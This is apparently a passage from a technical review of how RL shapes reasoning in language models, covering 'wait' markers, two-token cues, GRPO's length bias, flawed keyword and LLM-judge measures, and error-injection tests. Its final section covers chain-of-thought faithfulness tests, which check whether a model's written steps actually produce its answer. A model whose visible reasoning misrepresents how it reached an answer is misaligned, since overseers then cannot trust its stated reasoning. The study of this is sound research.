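A model can lose a pattern during RL even after being trained on it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait". The model then generated the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word didn't appear once in three million tokens, and the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

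Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so RL favored shorter responses. But when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, "wait" still vanished. They conclude that their RL recipe penalized the word itself. When the fine-tuning solutions used the neutral word "Next" in place of "Wait", the drop was only somewhat smaller, with RL cutting "Next" to about 12% of its earlier rate. The solutions used "wait" only to open sentences, so the model may have learned a verbal habit that had little connection to checking, and RL removed it because it didn't help.

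RL also doesn't always amplify a marker that the base model uses often. At step 400 of Olmo 3's released RL-Zero run, "wait" was 1.58 times as frequent as in the base model. At the same step of Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run, which started from the same base model but had no penalty for drifting away from it, the word was only 0.81 times as frequent as in the base model. The training data made reflection available in both runs, and the RL recipe determined whether "wait" became more or less common. This weakens the inference that RL will make a model reflective because its base model was trained on reasoning traces. It is also another reason to distrust comparisons of starting models across different RL recipes.

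### Two tokens that do most of RL's work

If RL mostly selects among existing patterns, other methods should be able to select one too. Wang, Dravid and colleagues did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) by fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response. In Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. In Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, the same as the RL-trained version.

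The researchers found these openings without using correct answers. They listed the 20 openings that the model was most likely to write, used each one to sample 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most. Olmo scored between 27% and 47% with ten random openings, so the gain doesn't come from just any change to the opening.

In one problem, 834 students take music, and they make up two-thirds of the school. When Olmo's response opens with "Answer", the model writes 1002 and stops after five tokens. When it opens with "Okay", the model works through the fraction in 335 tokens and reaches the correct total, 1251.

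Left to itself, the model uses both kinds of opening. Its accuracy is an average over them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_c p(c)\,P(\text{correct} \mid c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of opening $c$. In 2,000 responses without a fixed opening, 29% began with the full stop and blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a full stop and a single line break, after which the model often wrote "Answer" or "Problem", and only 24.8% of those were correct. Of the remaining 15%, 45.6% were correct. The sum is 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or about 41.5%. If RL made every response start with the blank line but didn't change how the model continues, accuracy would rise by 30 points to about 72%. Forcing the blank line on every question gave 76.6%, so the opening's advantage doesn't come from appearing mainly on easy questions.

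Wang and colleagues found that RL does something similar. They gave the base and RL-trained models the same partial responses and compared their next-token predictions, which differed most at the first two positions and were similar after that. In their own RL run, the probability of the two-token cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65. They also had one model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other write the rest.

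| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL-trained | 43.7% |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 75.1% |
| RL-trained | Base | 77.7% |

This experiment is stronger evidence than the predictions because it measures how the difference affects the answers. The RL-trained model did barely better than the base model when continuing from the base model's opening, and the base model did as well as the RL-trained model when given the RL-trained model's opening. On these problems, practically all of the benefit of RL came from how the response began.

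On harder problems, the cue accounts for less of Olmo-3-7B's gain from RL. On AIME 2024, the model scored 12.0% without the cue, 23.3% with it and 35.2% after RL, so the cue accounts for only about half of the gain. On AIME 2025, the scores were 11.8%, 22.7% and 30.0%. However, each test has only 30 problems, and Qwen3-14B scored higher on AIME 2024 with the cue (30.0%) than after RL (26.6%). But Qwen's RL run lasted only 300 steps, trained a small set of added weights and capped responses at 4,096 tokens. Olmo's released RL-Zero model trained for more than 1,900 steps and R1-Zero for 10,400, and longer training may change more than the opening of a response.

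### Making "chicken" a cue to reason

"Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, so its effect presumably comes from the text that accompanied it in training. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces open with it. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mixture of 10 billion tokens. They then trained one copy of a checkpoint from before mid-training on the altered mixture and another copy on the original.

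With "Chicken" as the fixed opening, the model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500. Given a factorization problem, it invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text scored 37.2% and solved the factorization problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts. Both scores are low for Olmo because the training was a tenth of the usual length, but a full-length run showed the same effect at higher accuracy.

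After training on the edited mixture, the model still reached 38.3% accuracy when the researchers supplied the original cue, "Okay". But the probability that it would write "Okay" unprompted after the blank line and full stop had fallen from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, which may explain why it still did afterwards. Ordinary scores combine a model's ability to reason after a certain opening with its likelihood of producing that opening, and the edit separated the two.

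The same method worked on an instruction. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17%, up from 6%, and "Think step by step" gave 15%. A model can evidently treat such an instruction as a signal that reasoning usually follows, whatever the words mean.

These are the most direct experiments on the role of training data, since the researchers changed the text while keeping the checkpoint, the recipe and the order of the data fixed. But their reach is limited, because both model families they used, Olmo and SmolLM3, had mid-training with many synthetic traces that start alike, which is the ideal condition for a cue to form. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the openings the researchers tried was effective. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best opening added only two or three points, because the model usually wrote out a solution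 anyway.

### Trivial traces as a matter of elicitation

If RL brings out reflection in a base model, the patterns behind it were in text that the instruct version was also trained on. So if reflection doesn't appear in the instruct version, lack of exposure can't be the reason. Instruction tuning may have overwritten the patterns, or it may only have made the model unlikely to begin a response in a way that leads to them. Sampled traces look the same in both cases, but restoring overwritten patterns takes new training, while starting the response with a different word may be enough to bring out unlikely ones.

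Much of a trace's character can depend on its opening, as it did with Olmo-3-7B. Phrases that announce a check appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". Responses that began with "Problem" closely resembled the trivial traces that Zhou and colleagues described, and their accuracy was 6.3%. One restates the task, lists steps under the heading "Fine-grained rationale" and never calculates the answer. All these responses came from the same base model with the same weights, so a trivial trace doesn't require instruction tuning.

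On this account, Zhou and colleagues' instruct model wrote short, generic traces because instruction tuning had made it favour openings that lead to them. That fits their observation that responses shrank even when the language model was frozen. RL would correct this preference only if another opening earned more reward. For Olmo on MATH-500, responses with the good opening were correct almost three times as often as those with the most common bad one, so switching to it would earn much more reward. On Zhou and colleagues' two-option questions, deliberating may have offered no such advantage.

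The prompts may have added to the contrast. The base model's prompt ended with the start of a worked solution, which in effect gave it a fixed opening much longer than two tokens. If the instruct model had to choose its own first words, part of the reported difference comes from the prompts.

Wang and colleagues have tested cues on finished instruct models, but not on instruct models before and after an RL experiment. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with and without a blank line and "Okay" as the opening. Qwen3 has a setting that turns its long visible reasoning on or off.

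| Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 96.8% | 96.8% |

With reasoning off, the cue roughly doubled the length of Qwen3's responses and produced about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from turning reasoning on. Qwen3's short answers were therefore a default that the two-token cue could partly override. Olmo gained little, perhaps because its accuracy was already above 90%.

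Neither family is a good stand-in for the model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3's later training included reasoning traces, and Olmo 3 Instruct began from a checkpoint fine-tuned on them. A cue can bring out long reasoning in these models because they learned it after the base stage. These results don't show whether the same would happen in an instruct model that has seen only short answers since pretraining, which is the question that matters for the original claim. All of Wang and colleagues' RL runs start from base models.

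The swap experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could train the base and instruct versions with the same RL, then have each continue from the other's openings. If the instruct version began to do problem-specific work after the base version's opening, its trivial traces would come from a failure to elicit reasoning it can already do. If it returned to generic statements within a sentence or two, instruction tuning would have changed more than the opening.

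RL-trained models can also seem less capable than they are when the prompt changes. Olmo's RL-Zero model scored 75.0% on MATH-500 with the prompt from its training, but 52.8% with another common prompt. Adding the cue to the second prompt raised the score to 77.5%. On the easier GSM8K, the model scored 6.3% with the second prompt and 71.7% with the cue added. Someone who used only the second prompt would conclude that RL had achieved rather little, so an instruct model's reasoning after RL also needs to be tested with more than one prompt.

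### Checking without the word

Mistral-Small-24B is the hardest case for this view. Zeng and colleagues found that RL raised its rate of verification and backtracking from almost zero to about half of all responses. When Kou and colleagues sampled the same group's released model, they found "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer, too late to redirect the solution. If both measurements are right, the model learned to check its work under RL but expressed this with words other than "wait".

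The history of a model's use of "wait" therefore doesn't show how its reflection developed. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in their title they claim only that models inherit the word. In their runs from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait" either, and nearly all the remaining sentence openers from their list were "however". A count of "wait" would not include a recalculation that begins with "however" or with no marker.

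Defenders of the training-data view can reply that "almost zero" is not zero. Mistral's pretraining text surely included people checking their sums, and RL can turn a rare behaviour into a common one. This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute. If any behaviour that appears under RL counts as latent in the base model, no result could count against the claim that RL only selects. It would also shrink the difference between the two sides, since Zhou and colleagues could agree that the base model had rare instances of checking and that RL made them common. (The size of the rise is itself uncertain, because it depends on GPT-4o's labels, and Kou and colleagues found that such labels can mislead.)

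A stricter version of the view would predict which behaviours RL can bring out, based on what the training text contains and how often. Nobody outside Mistral can check this prediction on its models, because their training data isn't public, but Olmo 3's data is. Wang and colleagues have already retrained Olmo 3 on edited mid-training data, and the same procedure could remove the reasoning traces. Researchers could then run identical RL on the models with and without the traces, and look for recalculation and changes of method, whatever words the models use for them. This would show whether the traces supply the behaviour or only its vocabulary.

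## What length, reflective words and automated judges can and cannot show

Researchers need an automated measure to look for rechecking or changes of method in thousands of traces. Zhou and colleagues used response length, supported by a few printed examples. Other groups counted reflective words or had a second language model label what each trace contained. These measures take little enough compute to run throughout training, and most of the claims on both sides depend on them. But each can rise while the reasoning stays the same, and they sometimes give conflicting results for the same traces.

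### How the training formula can lengthen wrong answers

When responses grow during RL, it is tempting to infer that the model is learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues pointed out that some of the growth can come from the division by length in the original GRPO formula, which gives every token in response $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ the length. Take a group of eight responses, two of them correct, so that the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Suppose two of the wrong responses make the same fatal slip, after which one stops at 200 tokens and the other rambles on to 800. Two correct responses of the same lengths are included for comparison.

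| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1.73 | +0.0087 |
| Correct, long | 800 | +1.73 | +0.0022 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.58 | −0.0029 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −0.58 | −0.0007 |

Where the two wrong responses diverge, training discourages stopping four times as strongly as it discourages continuing. The model therefore learns to keep writing after a mistake, even though the extra text never corrects the answer. When the work is correct, the same division by length favours stopping early.

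Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Each token then gets the response's reward minus the group's mean, which is −0.25 for every wrong response in this example, however long it is. They compared the two formulas on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this later growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test sets, with similar accuracy. So GRPO's formula caused only some of the growth.

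PPO implementations can have the same problem as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but the researchers found that all five open-source implementations they examined do, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

It is less clear that this bias explains the growth in R1-Zero's response length. On 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that correct responses averaged 621 characters in the base model and 4,965 in R1-Zero, while wrong ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206, so both grew about eightfold. A bias towards long wrong answers should have lengthened the wrong ones more, especially as the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are presumably harder. However, these averages exclude responses that hit the length limit, which may include many long wrong ones.

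Cut-off responses also distort averages in a simpler way. Suppose 95 of 100 responses finish after 500 tokens and five run on to a limit of 8,192. The average is 885 tokens. If 15 responses reach the limit instead, the average rises to 1,654, although the others still finish after 500 tokens. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the share of responses cut off at the limit separately from the average length of those that finished. In most of their models, less than 5% of responses were cut off while finished responses got longer, which makes it more likely that the growth was real. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy improved while the length of finished responses barely changed, and changes in the overall average came mainly from the share cut off.

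Length also depends on what the model trains on. *SRPO* (2025), a report by Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team, describes RL on the base model Qwen2.5-32B with mathematics, with code, and with both. Responses grew steadily longer with mathematics but hardly at all with code, even though training on code improved the model's coding scores. In the report's example from the code-trained model, the thinking section is empty and the program follows immediately. The same model left the thinking section empty on a mathematics problem, but worked through the problem in its answer. RL on a base model can therefore lead to an empty thinking section, which doesn't prove that the model didn't work through the problem.

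### Why length falls before it rises

In several early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, responses first got shorter and then suddenly longer, and the researchers took the increase for an "aha moment". A pilot study from Sea AI Lab, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gave a more mundane explanation. The group published it on 7 February 2025, six weeks before its paper on Dr. GRPO.

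The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 500 MATH questions at ten temperatures, which gave 40,000 responses per base model, and searched them for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". They also read responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that its rechecking could turn out in four ways:

- It confirms an answer that was already correct.
- It corrects a mistake.
- It introduces a mistake. In their example, the model has the correct solution, x = 12, and changes it to x = 4.
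- It goes round in circles and never produces a valid answer.

They call rechecking "superficial self-reflection" when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one or fails to reach a correct one. They then counted reflective phrases in responses from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At the temperatures they tried, most of the phrases occurred in responses with wrong answers, and the researchers concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection.

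The count only weakly supports that conclusion. In the group's later tests, this model got only 33% of MATH-500 right with the same style of prompt. If about two-thirds of responses are wrong, most reflective phrases will appear in wrong responses even if they have no effect on the answer. Hard questions probably produce both more rechecking and more mistakes. And because the researchers counted phrases instead of responses, one response stuck in a loop can add dozens to the count.

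The net effect of rechecking on accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of correct answers made wrong, so measuring it requires knowing the answer before the recheck as well as after. The share of rechecks that end in a wrong answer can be high even when rechecking helps. If a model rechecks its answer in 100 responses, it might confirm a correct answer in 40, correct a wrong one in 10, change a correct one to a wrong one in 5, and stay wrong in 45. Half the rechecks would end in a wrong answer, but accuracy would rise from 45% to 50%.

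Liu and colleagues later made a fairer comparison for R1-Zero itself. They sampled 100 responses to each question on which the model sometimes reflected, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection to the same question. For nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing within a question removes the effect of difficulty, but not the possibility that the model reflects mainly when an attempt is going badly. In that case, reflective responses could be no more accurate than the others even if reflection helped.

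The pilot study's explanation of response length comes from training the base model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on the number puzzle Countdown. The reward was 0 if the program could not read the answer, 0.1 if the answer was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to get the 0.1 reward by stopping in time and putting its answer in the right place. Long, unreadable responses became rarer, so the average length fell. After that, the model began to get the full reward by trying more combinations, which made its correct responses longer. Wordy but unsuccessful rechecking also became more common and contributed to the increase in length.

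The way GRPO normalizes rewards helps explain why the model learned the format first. If one response in eight earns 0.1 for format and the others earn nothing, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response the same advantage as a single correct answer would get if the others earned nothing. Once all eight responses earn at least 0.1, format no longer distinguishes them, and only correctness can raise the reward.

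On the study's original web page, Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the growth in length to RL optimizing the reward rules rather than to emerging self-reflection. This contrast is too sharp, because in their own account the model earns more reward by retrying more, and trying again after a failed attempt is a large part of what other researchers mean by reflection. Their run does show that length can start to rise without the model gaining a new ability, since the base model already retried before training.

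A second attempt rarely helps on a question with two options, so their account doesn't explain why responses from Zhou and colleagues' base model grew longer.

In a second run, on about 8,000 MATH problems, response length fell for roughly 1,700 gradient steps and then rose, but the number of reflective phrases did not follow the same pattern. The group published before the run finished, when it had covered the equivalent of only 48 steps of the experiment the group was imitating.

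### What a list of words leaves out

The result of a keyword count depends first on which words are counted. The pilot study found no reflective phrases in the output of Llama-3.1-8B. The same group's later paper used a different list and reports that "think again" is common in the output of Llama models. Both studies left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, but DeepSeek-AI and Kou and colleagues counted it.

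Even a cautious list of reflective phrases picks up uses in which the model isn't reconsidering anything. Liu and colleagues' list includes "check again", but in one response they print, the model uses the phrase to describe a step in a search procedure ("increase k and check again").

A keyword search can miss more cases of checking than it falsely identifies. In the run that Zeng and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Math-7B, keywords stayed rare while GPT-4o identified more and more checking. They read the passages GPT-4o had picked out and found that many contained none of their seven keywords.

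Their printed examples are less reassuring about GPT-4o. In one, the model has to find $a$ from facts about seven integers whose smallest and largest average 42. It correctly derives $a = 27$ but then lists the integers incorrectly, and its check gives an average of 23. It outputs "Let's try again", picks a different pair, gets 27 instead of 42, writes that this equals $a$, and stops. Zeng and colleagues present this as backtracking without a keyword, though "try again" is on their keyword list. The model never resolved the failed check, and its answer was right only because of the earlier algebra.

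Another example is meant to show the model silently verifying its work by recalculating a dot product and two vector lengths. But the printed trace calculates each quantity only once, on the way to the answer, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary working. So the two measures disagree partly because keywords miss real checks, and the disagreement may also be partly due to GPT-4o labelling normal steps as checks.

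The use of a word can also change during training. Kou and colleagues compared solutions to one MATH problem from different points in Olmo 3's RL from the base model. In solutions of similar length, "wait" appeared 10 times before RL, 16 partway through and 36 at the end. In the base model's solution, it introduced questions about a result, such as "Wait, is that correct?" In the final model's solution, it also introduced restatements of things that were already right, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The rise from 10 to 36 therefore doesn't mean that such questions became 3.6 times as frequent.

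Sampling settings can affect how often a model writes "wait" almost as much as training does. The final Olmo model wrote it about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29% of its responses reached the length limit. The base model wrote it about 5 times per 1,000 tokens at either temperature. Comparing two models' use of "wait" therefore requires the same settings for both, and the size of the difference may change with the settings.

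### Using one language model to judge another

An automated judge can recognize a check that contains no reflective keyword, which is why many studies use one. But the wording of the prompt can bias the result. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and to look for others beyond those listed. Studies also define the behaviors differently. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model looks for the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It tries 496, sees that 3 doesn't divide it, and moves on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labeled this self-reflection, which Liu and colleagues count as an error. Under Zeng and colleagues' definitions, the same response could reasonably qualify as enumeration or even backtracking.

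Liu and colleagues therefore counted a question only if the keyword search and the judge both found reflection in at least one of its eight responses. This removes many false positives, including the two just described, but it also discards every check that uses none of the keywords, and the judge was used mainly to find those.

The share of responses that contain a behaviour can also rise because longer responses offer more chances to find it. Suppose a judge marks 5% of all 100-token passages as verification, both before and after training. A response of 300 tokens then has a 14% chance of containing at least one marked passage, and a response of 1,200 tokens has a 46% chance. In Zeng and colleagues' run, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and its rates of verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold. Length alone could produce a rise of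 that size, but it could not take Mistral-Small-24B from almost zero to about half, so that result is harder to dismiss. Also reporting the rate per 1,000 tokens would separate the effect of length from a change in how often the behaviour occurs.

Kou and colleagues compared automated judges with human annotators at identifying revisions, meaning sentences in which the model changes an earlier value, contradicts an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences from Olmo 3's base model and from a late stage of its RL. They settled each label by discussion, without knowing what the judges had decided. The table shows the estimated share of all sentences that are revisions.

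| Labeller | Base model | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common according to the panel, but half as common according to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had chosen as their main judge before the audit. A paper relying on that judge would have reported that RL suppresses revision.

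The usual check on a judge might not have caught this. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On these sentences, kappa was 0.64 for the misleading judge and not much higher, 0.71, for the other. The sample deliberately covered sentences with and without reflective words, and the researchers then weighted the results to represent the full text. Sentences without reflective words make up most of that text, so a few mistakes on them can shift the estimated rate a lot while hardly affecting kappa.

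A constant error rate would not have reversed the trend. If a share $q$ of sentences are revisions, and the judge detects a share $s$ of them but also flags a share $f$ of the other sentences, the rate it reports is

$$r = sq + f(1-q)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are fixed and $s$ is greater than $f$, $r$ rises whenever $q$ does. Given the panel's figures for $q$, the judge must have wrongly flagged at least 25% of ordinary sentences from the base model, but at most about 15% of those from the later one. This difference in error rates is a serious concern for comparisons of base and instruct models, because their prose differs even more.

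The audit was small, so the panel's 15.9% has a wide 95% interval, from 4.4% to 36.0%. Because the annotators agreed on each label through discussion, we can't tell how often they would have differed. The judge that made the errors was a fairly weak open model, so the result doesn't overturn findings based on GPT-4o. But Zeng and colleagues did their own check by reading only passages that GPT-4o had already marked, which can show that keywords miss something but not whether GPT-4o's errors changed during training. To test that, they would have needed people to label random passages from before and after training.

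### Injecting an error and watching for a reaction

Kou and colleagues also devised a test that needs no judge. They take a correct partial solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continues both versions, and a program records whether a reflective marker appears within the next two sentences. If the marker indicates that the model has detected an error, it should appear more often in the version with the error.

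The hit rate (HR) is the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share with a marker when there was no error. The researchers combine them using two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals:

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\right]$$

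Here $z$ converts a probability into the corresponding position on a standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$. The sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps. The criterion, $c$, is higher for a model that produces the marker less often overall, and negative for one that produces it frequently.

A model that writes a marker after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps would have a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about 0.29, since $z(0.6)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.2)$ about −0.84. A model that writes it after 90% of errors and 57% of correct steps would also have a $d'$ of about 1.1, but a $c$ of about −0.73. The second model is no better at telling errors from correct steps, but a keyword count would make it look much more reflective because it uses the marker far more often. A model that writes the marker equally often after errors and correct steps has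 a $d'$ of zero, however often it uses the marker.

The table gives the results for three of Olmo's training runs. The counts cover every marker on a list that includes "but" and "however" as well as "wait".

| RL run | $d'$ before RL | $d'$ after RL | $c$ before RL | $c$ after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, from the base model | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| 7B, after SFT and preference tuning | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
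| 32B, after SFT and preference tuning | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

In the run from the base model, markers became both more frequent and better at separating errors from correct steps. For "wait" alone, the hit rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and the false-alarm rate from 19.9% to 25.4%. Before the main run, Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, just as overused expressions in human languages tend to lose their meaning. The result is good evidence that reflective language after RL from a base model isn't only decoration.

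RL changed the models that had been through SFT much less than the base models, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes RL less effective. The fine-tuned 7B model scored 0.82 before RL and 1.02 after, which is within the 95% interval of the base model's final score (0.97 to 1.24). It had already learned much of what the base model learned from RL, because its SFT data contained long reasoning traces. We therefore can't infer much from this comparison about an ordinary instruct model.

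Even after RL, "wait" is poor evidence that a particular step is wrong. If one step in twenty contains an error and the model writes "wait" at the rates Kou and colleagues measured, only about 13% of the steps followed by "wait" are wrong, compared with about 11% for the base model.

The test covers only arithmetic slips that someone else has put into the text, whereas the serious mistakes in a model's own reasoning often lie in the choice of method, as in the example where a rectangle's perimeter was mistaken for its area. The test also records only whether the model wrote a marker, not whether it fixed the mistake, so a model that corrects the number without writing a marker is counted as a miss. This makes the test unsuitable for models such as Mistral-Small-24B after RL, which may check their work but almost never write "wait".

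A better test would check whether the model corrects the wrong value, but that is harder to automate than it sounds. In a related experiment, Kou and colleagues wrote a rule to detect when a model replaced a value it had stated earlier. Another language model examined 50 passages that the rule had flagged and confirmed only five. With an injected error, the experimenter at least knows which number is wrong and what it should be, so a program could look for the right value in the steps that follow.

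### Measuring the shape of a trace

More recent work tries to describe how a trace is organized. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions and found that longer traces, and traces with more review of earlier steps, tended to be less accurate. The paper represents each trace as a graph and calculates the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in branches the model later abandons. If a model spends five of 20 steps on an approach it gives up, the fraction is 0.25. In every model, this fraction predicted correctness better than length or the amount of review did.

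The correlation could simply reflect hard questions causing more false starts, so the researchers ran two further tests. When they sampled several traces and chose the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy rose more than when they chose by the other measures. Editing failed branches out of traces also improved accuracy significantly, which suggests that an abandoned attempt can cause errors in later steps.

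However, the failed-step fraction is nearly useless for identifying trivial traces. The box-and-desk trace contains no attempts that could be abandoned, so it gets a perfect score of zero. The measure also shouldn't guide the choice of training examples without further evidence, because in Cai and colleagues' Countdown experiments, demonstrations with one failed branch prepared a model for RL much better than flawless ones.

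Detecting a trivial trace requires checking whether it contains any work particular to the question. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label whether a trace contains concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and varied reasoning vocabulary. Traces that scored well on the paper's separate measures of causal importance and verifiability were much more likely to have these traits, especially the concrete steps and calculations. SFT also made all three traits more common than in the initial model, which suggests that fine-tuning does not always empty traces of content. The labels have the weaknesses of any automated judge, but a judge can more reliably tell whether a trace contains a calculation than whether it is reflective. Zhou and colleagues could have used similar labels to report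 what share of each model's traces was trivial.

Other researchers record how the steps connect. *ARBOR* (2026) reviews existing measures of repetition, overthinking (the number of further solution attempts after the first correct answer) and premature changes of approach. It argues that these measures all use the text of single steps or of the whole trace, and that none records how a step depends on earlier ones. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts the claims in a trace and links each to the claims it follows from. Its measures remain comparable across puzzles and levels of difficulty.

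A graph of this kind would show that the final answer in the seven-integers trace depends on the early algebra and that no later step uses the failed check. It would also show that no measurement supports the box-and-desk answer. But a language model does part of the extraction, so the graphs need the same human audit as any other judge's labels, on traces from every model being compared. The links also show only the structure of the written argument, which may differ from how the model reached its answer.

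## Testing whether the written steps produce the answer

A model may reach an answer before it writes anything, then write steps that lead to it. Those steps could contain careful calculations that played no part in the result. To test for this, researchers change the written steps and see whether the answer changes, or look for the answer in the model's internal states while it is still writing. These tests show whether the answer depends on the steps, but not whether the steps are logically valid.

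### Cutting, corrupting and replacing a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests that later studies still use. The researchers studied a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant with RL on human preferences. It predates the reasoning models discussed so far, and its traces were much shorter, averaging four sentences. The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, then altered the traces in four ways.

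In their simplest test, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, starting with no trace, and ask the model for its answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three sentences probably didn't determine it.

In the next test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the 24% is changed to 20%, it gets 6%, which is not among the options, and picks 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% is slightly closer.

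The researchers also replaced the whole trace with a row of dots to test whether the extra tokens help by giving the model more room to compute, whatever they contain. Accuracy did not improve with any number of dots. Finally, they had a model reword the trace, in case the original wording contained information that a human reader would miss. Accuracy stayed about the same.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or corrupted the trace.

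| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On AQuA, the model's answers depended heavily on its trace, which raised accuracy by 15 points. On ARC Easy, they mostly didn't depend on the trace, which is unsurprising when the model could get 96% without one. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. On HellaSwag, the trace lowered accuracy.

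An answer can therefore depend on a trace that doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues' base model wrote long, reflective traces but did little better than chance on depth questions. Those traces might still pass every causal test, because the model could have reached its wrong answers by following poor reasoning.

A model that can already answer a question has less use for a trace, so it is a mistake to treat an ignored trace as a sign of poor reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that smaller models often relied on their traces more than larger ones did, and that models relied on them less for easier addition problems. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) takes its title from this confusion between accuracy and unfaithfulness. Comparisons of base and instruct models are especially prone to it, because the instruct version usually scores higher before RL and so has less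 to gain from writing a trace.

The corruption test is also less reliable when the model can repair mistakes. Suppose the model continues from the false 20%, then corrects it to the 24% given in the question and still answers 7.2%. The test counts the trace as ignored because the answer hasn't changed, even though the model used the trace to find and correct the error. Kou and colleagues' error-injection test would count such an explicit correction as a success. The corruption test will therefore understate use of the trace more for models that reflect more.

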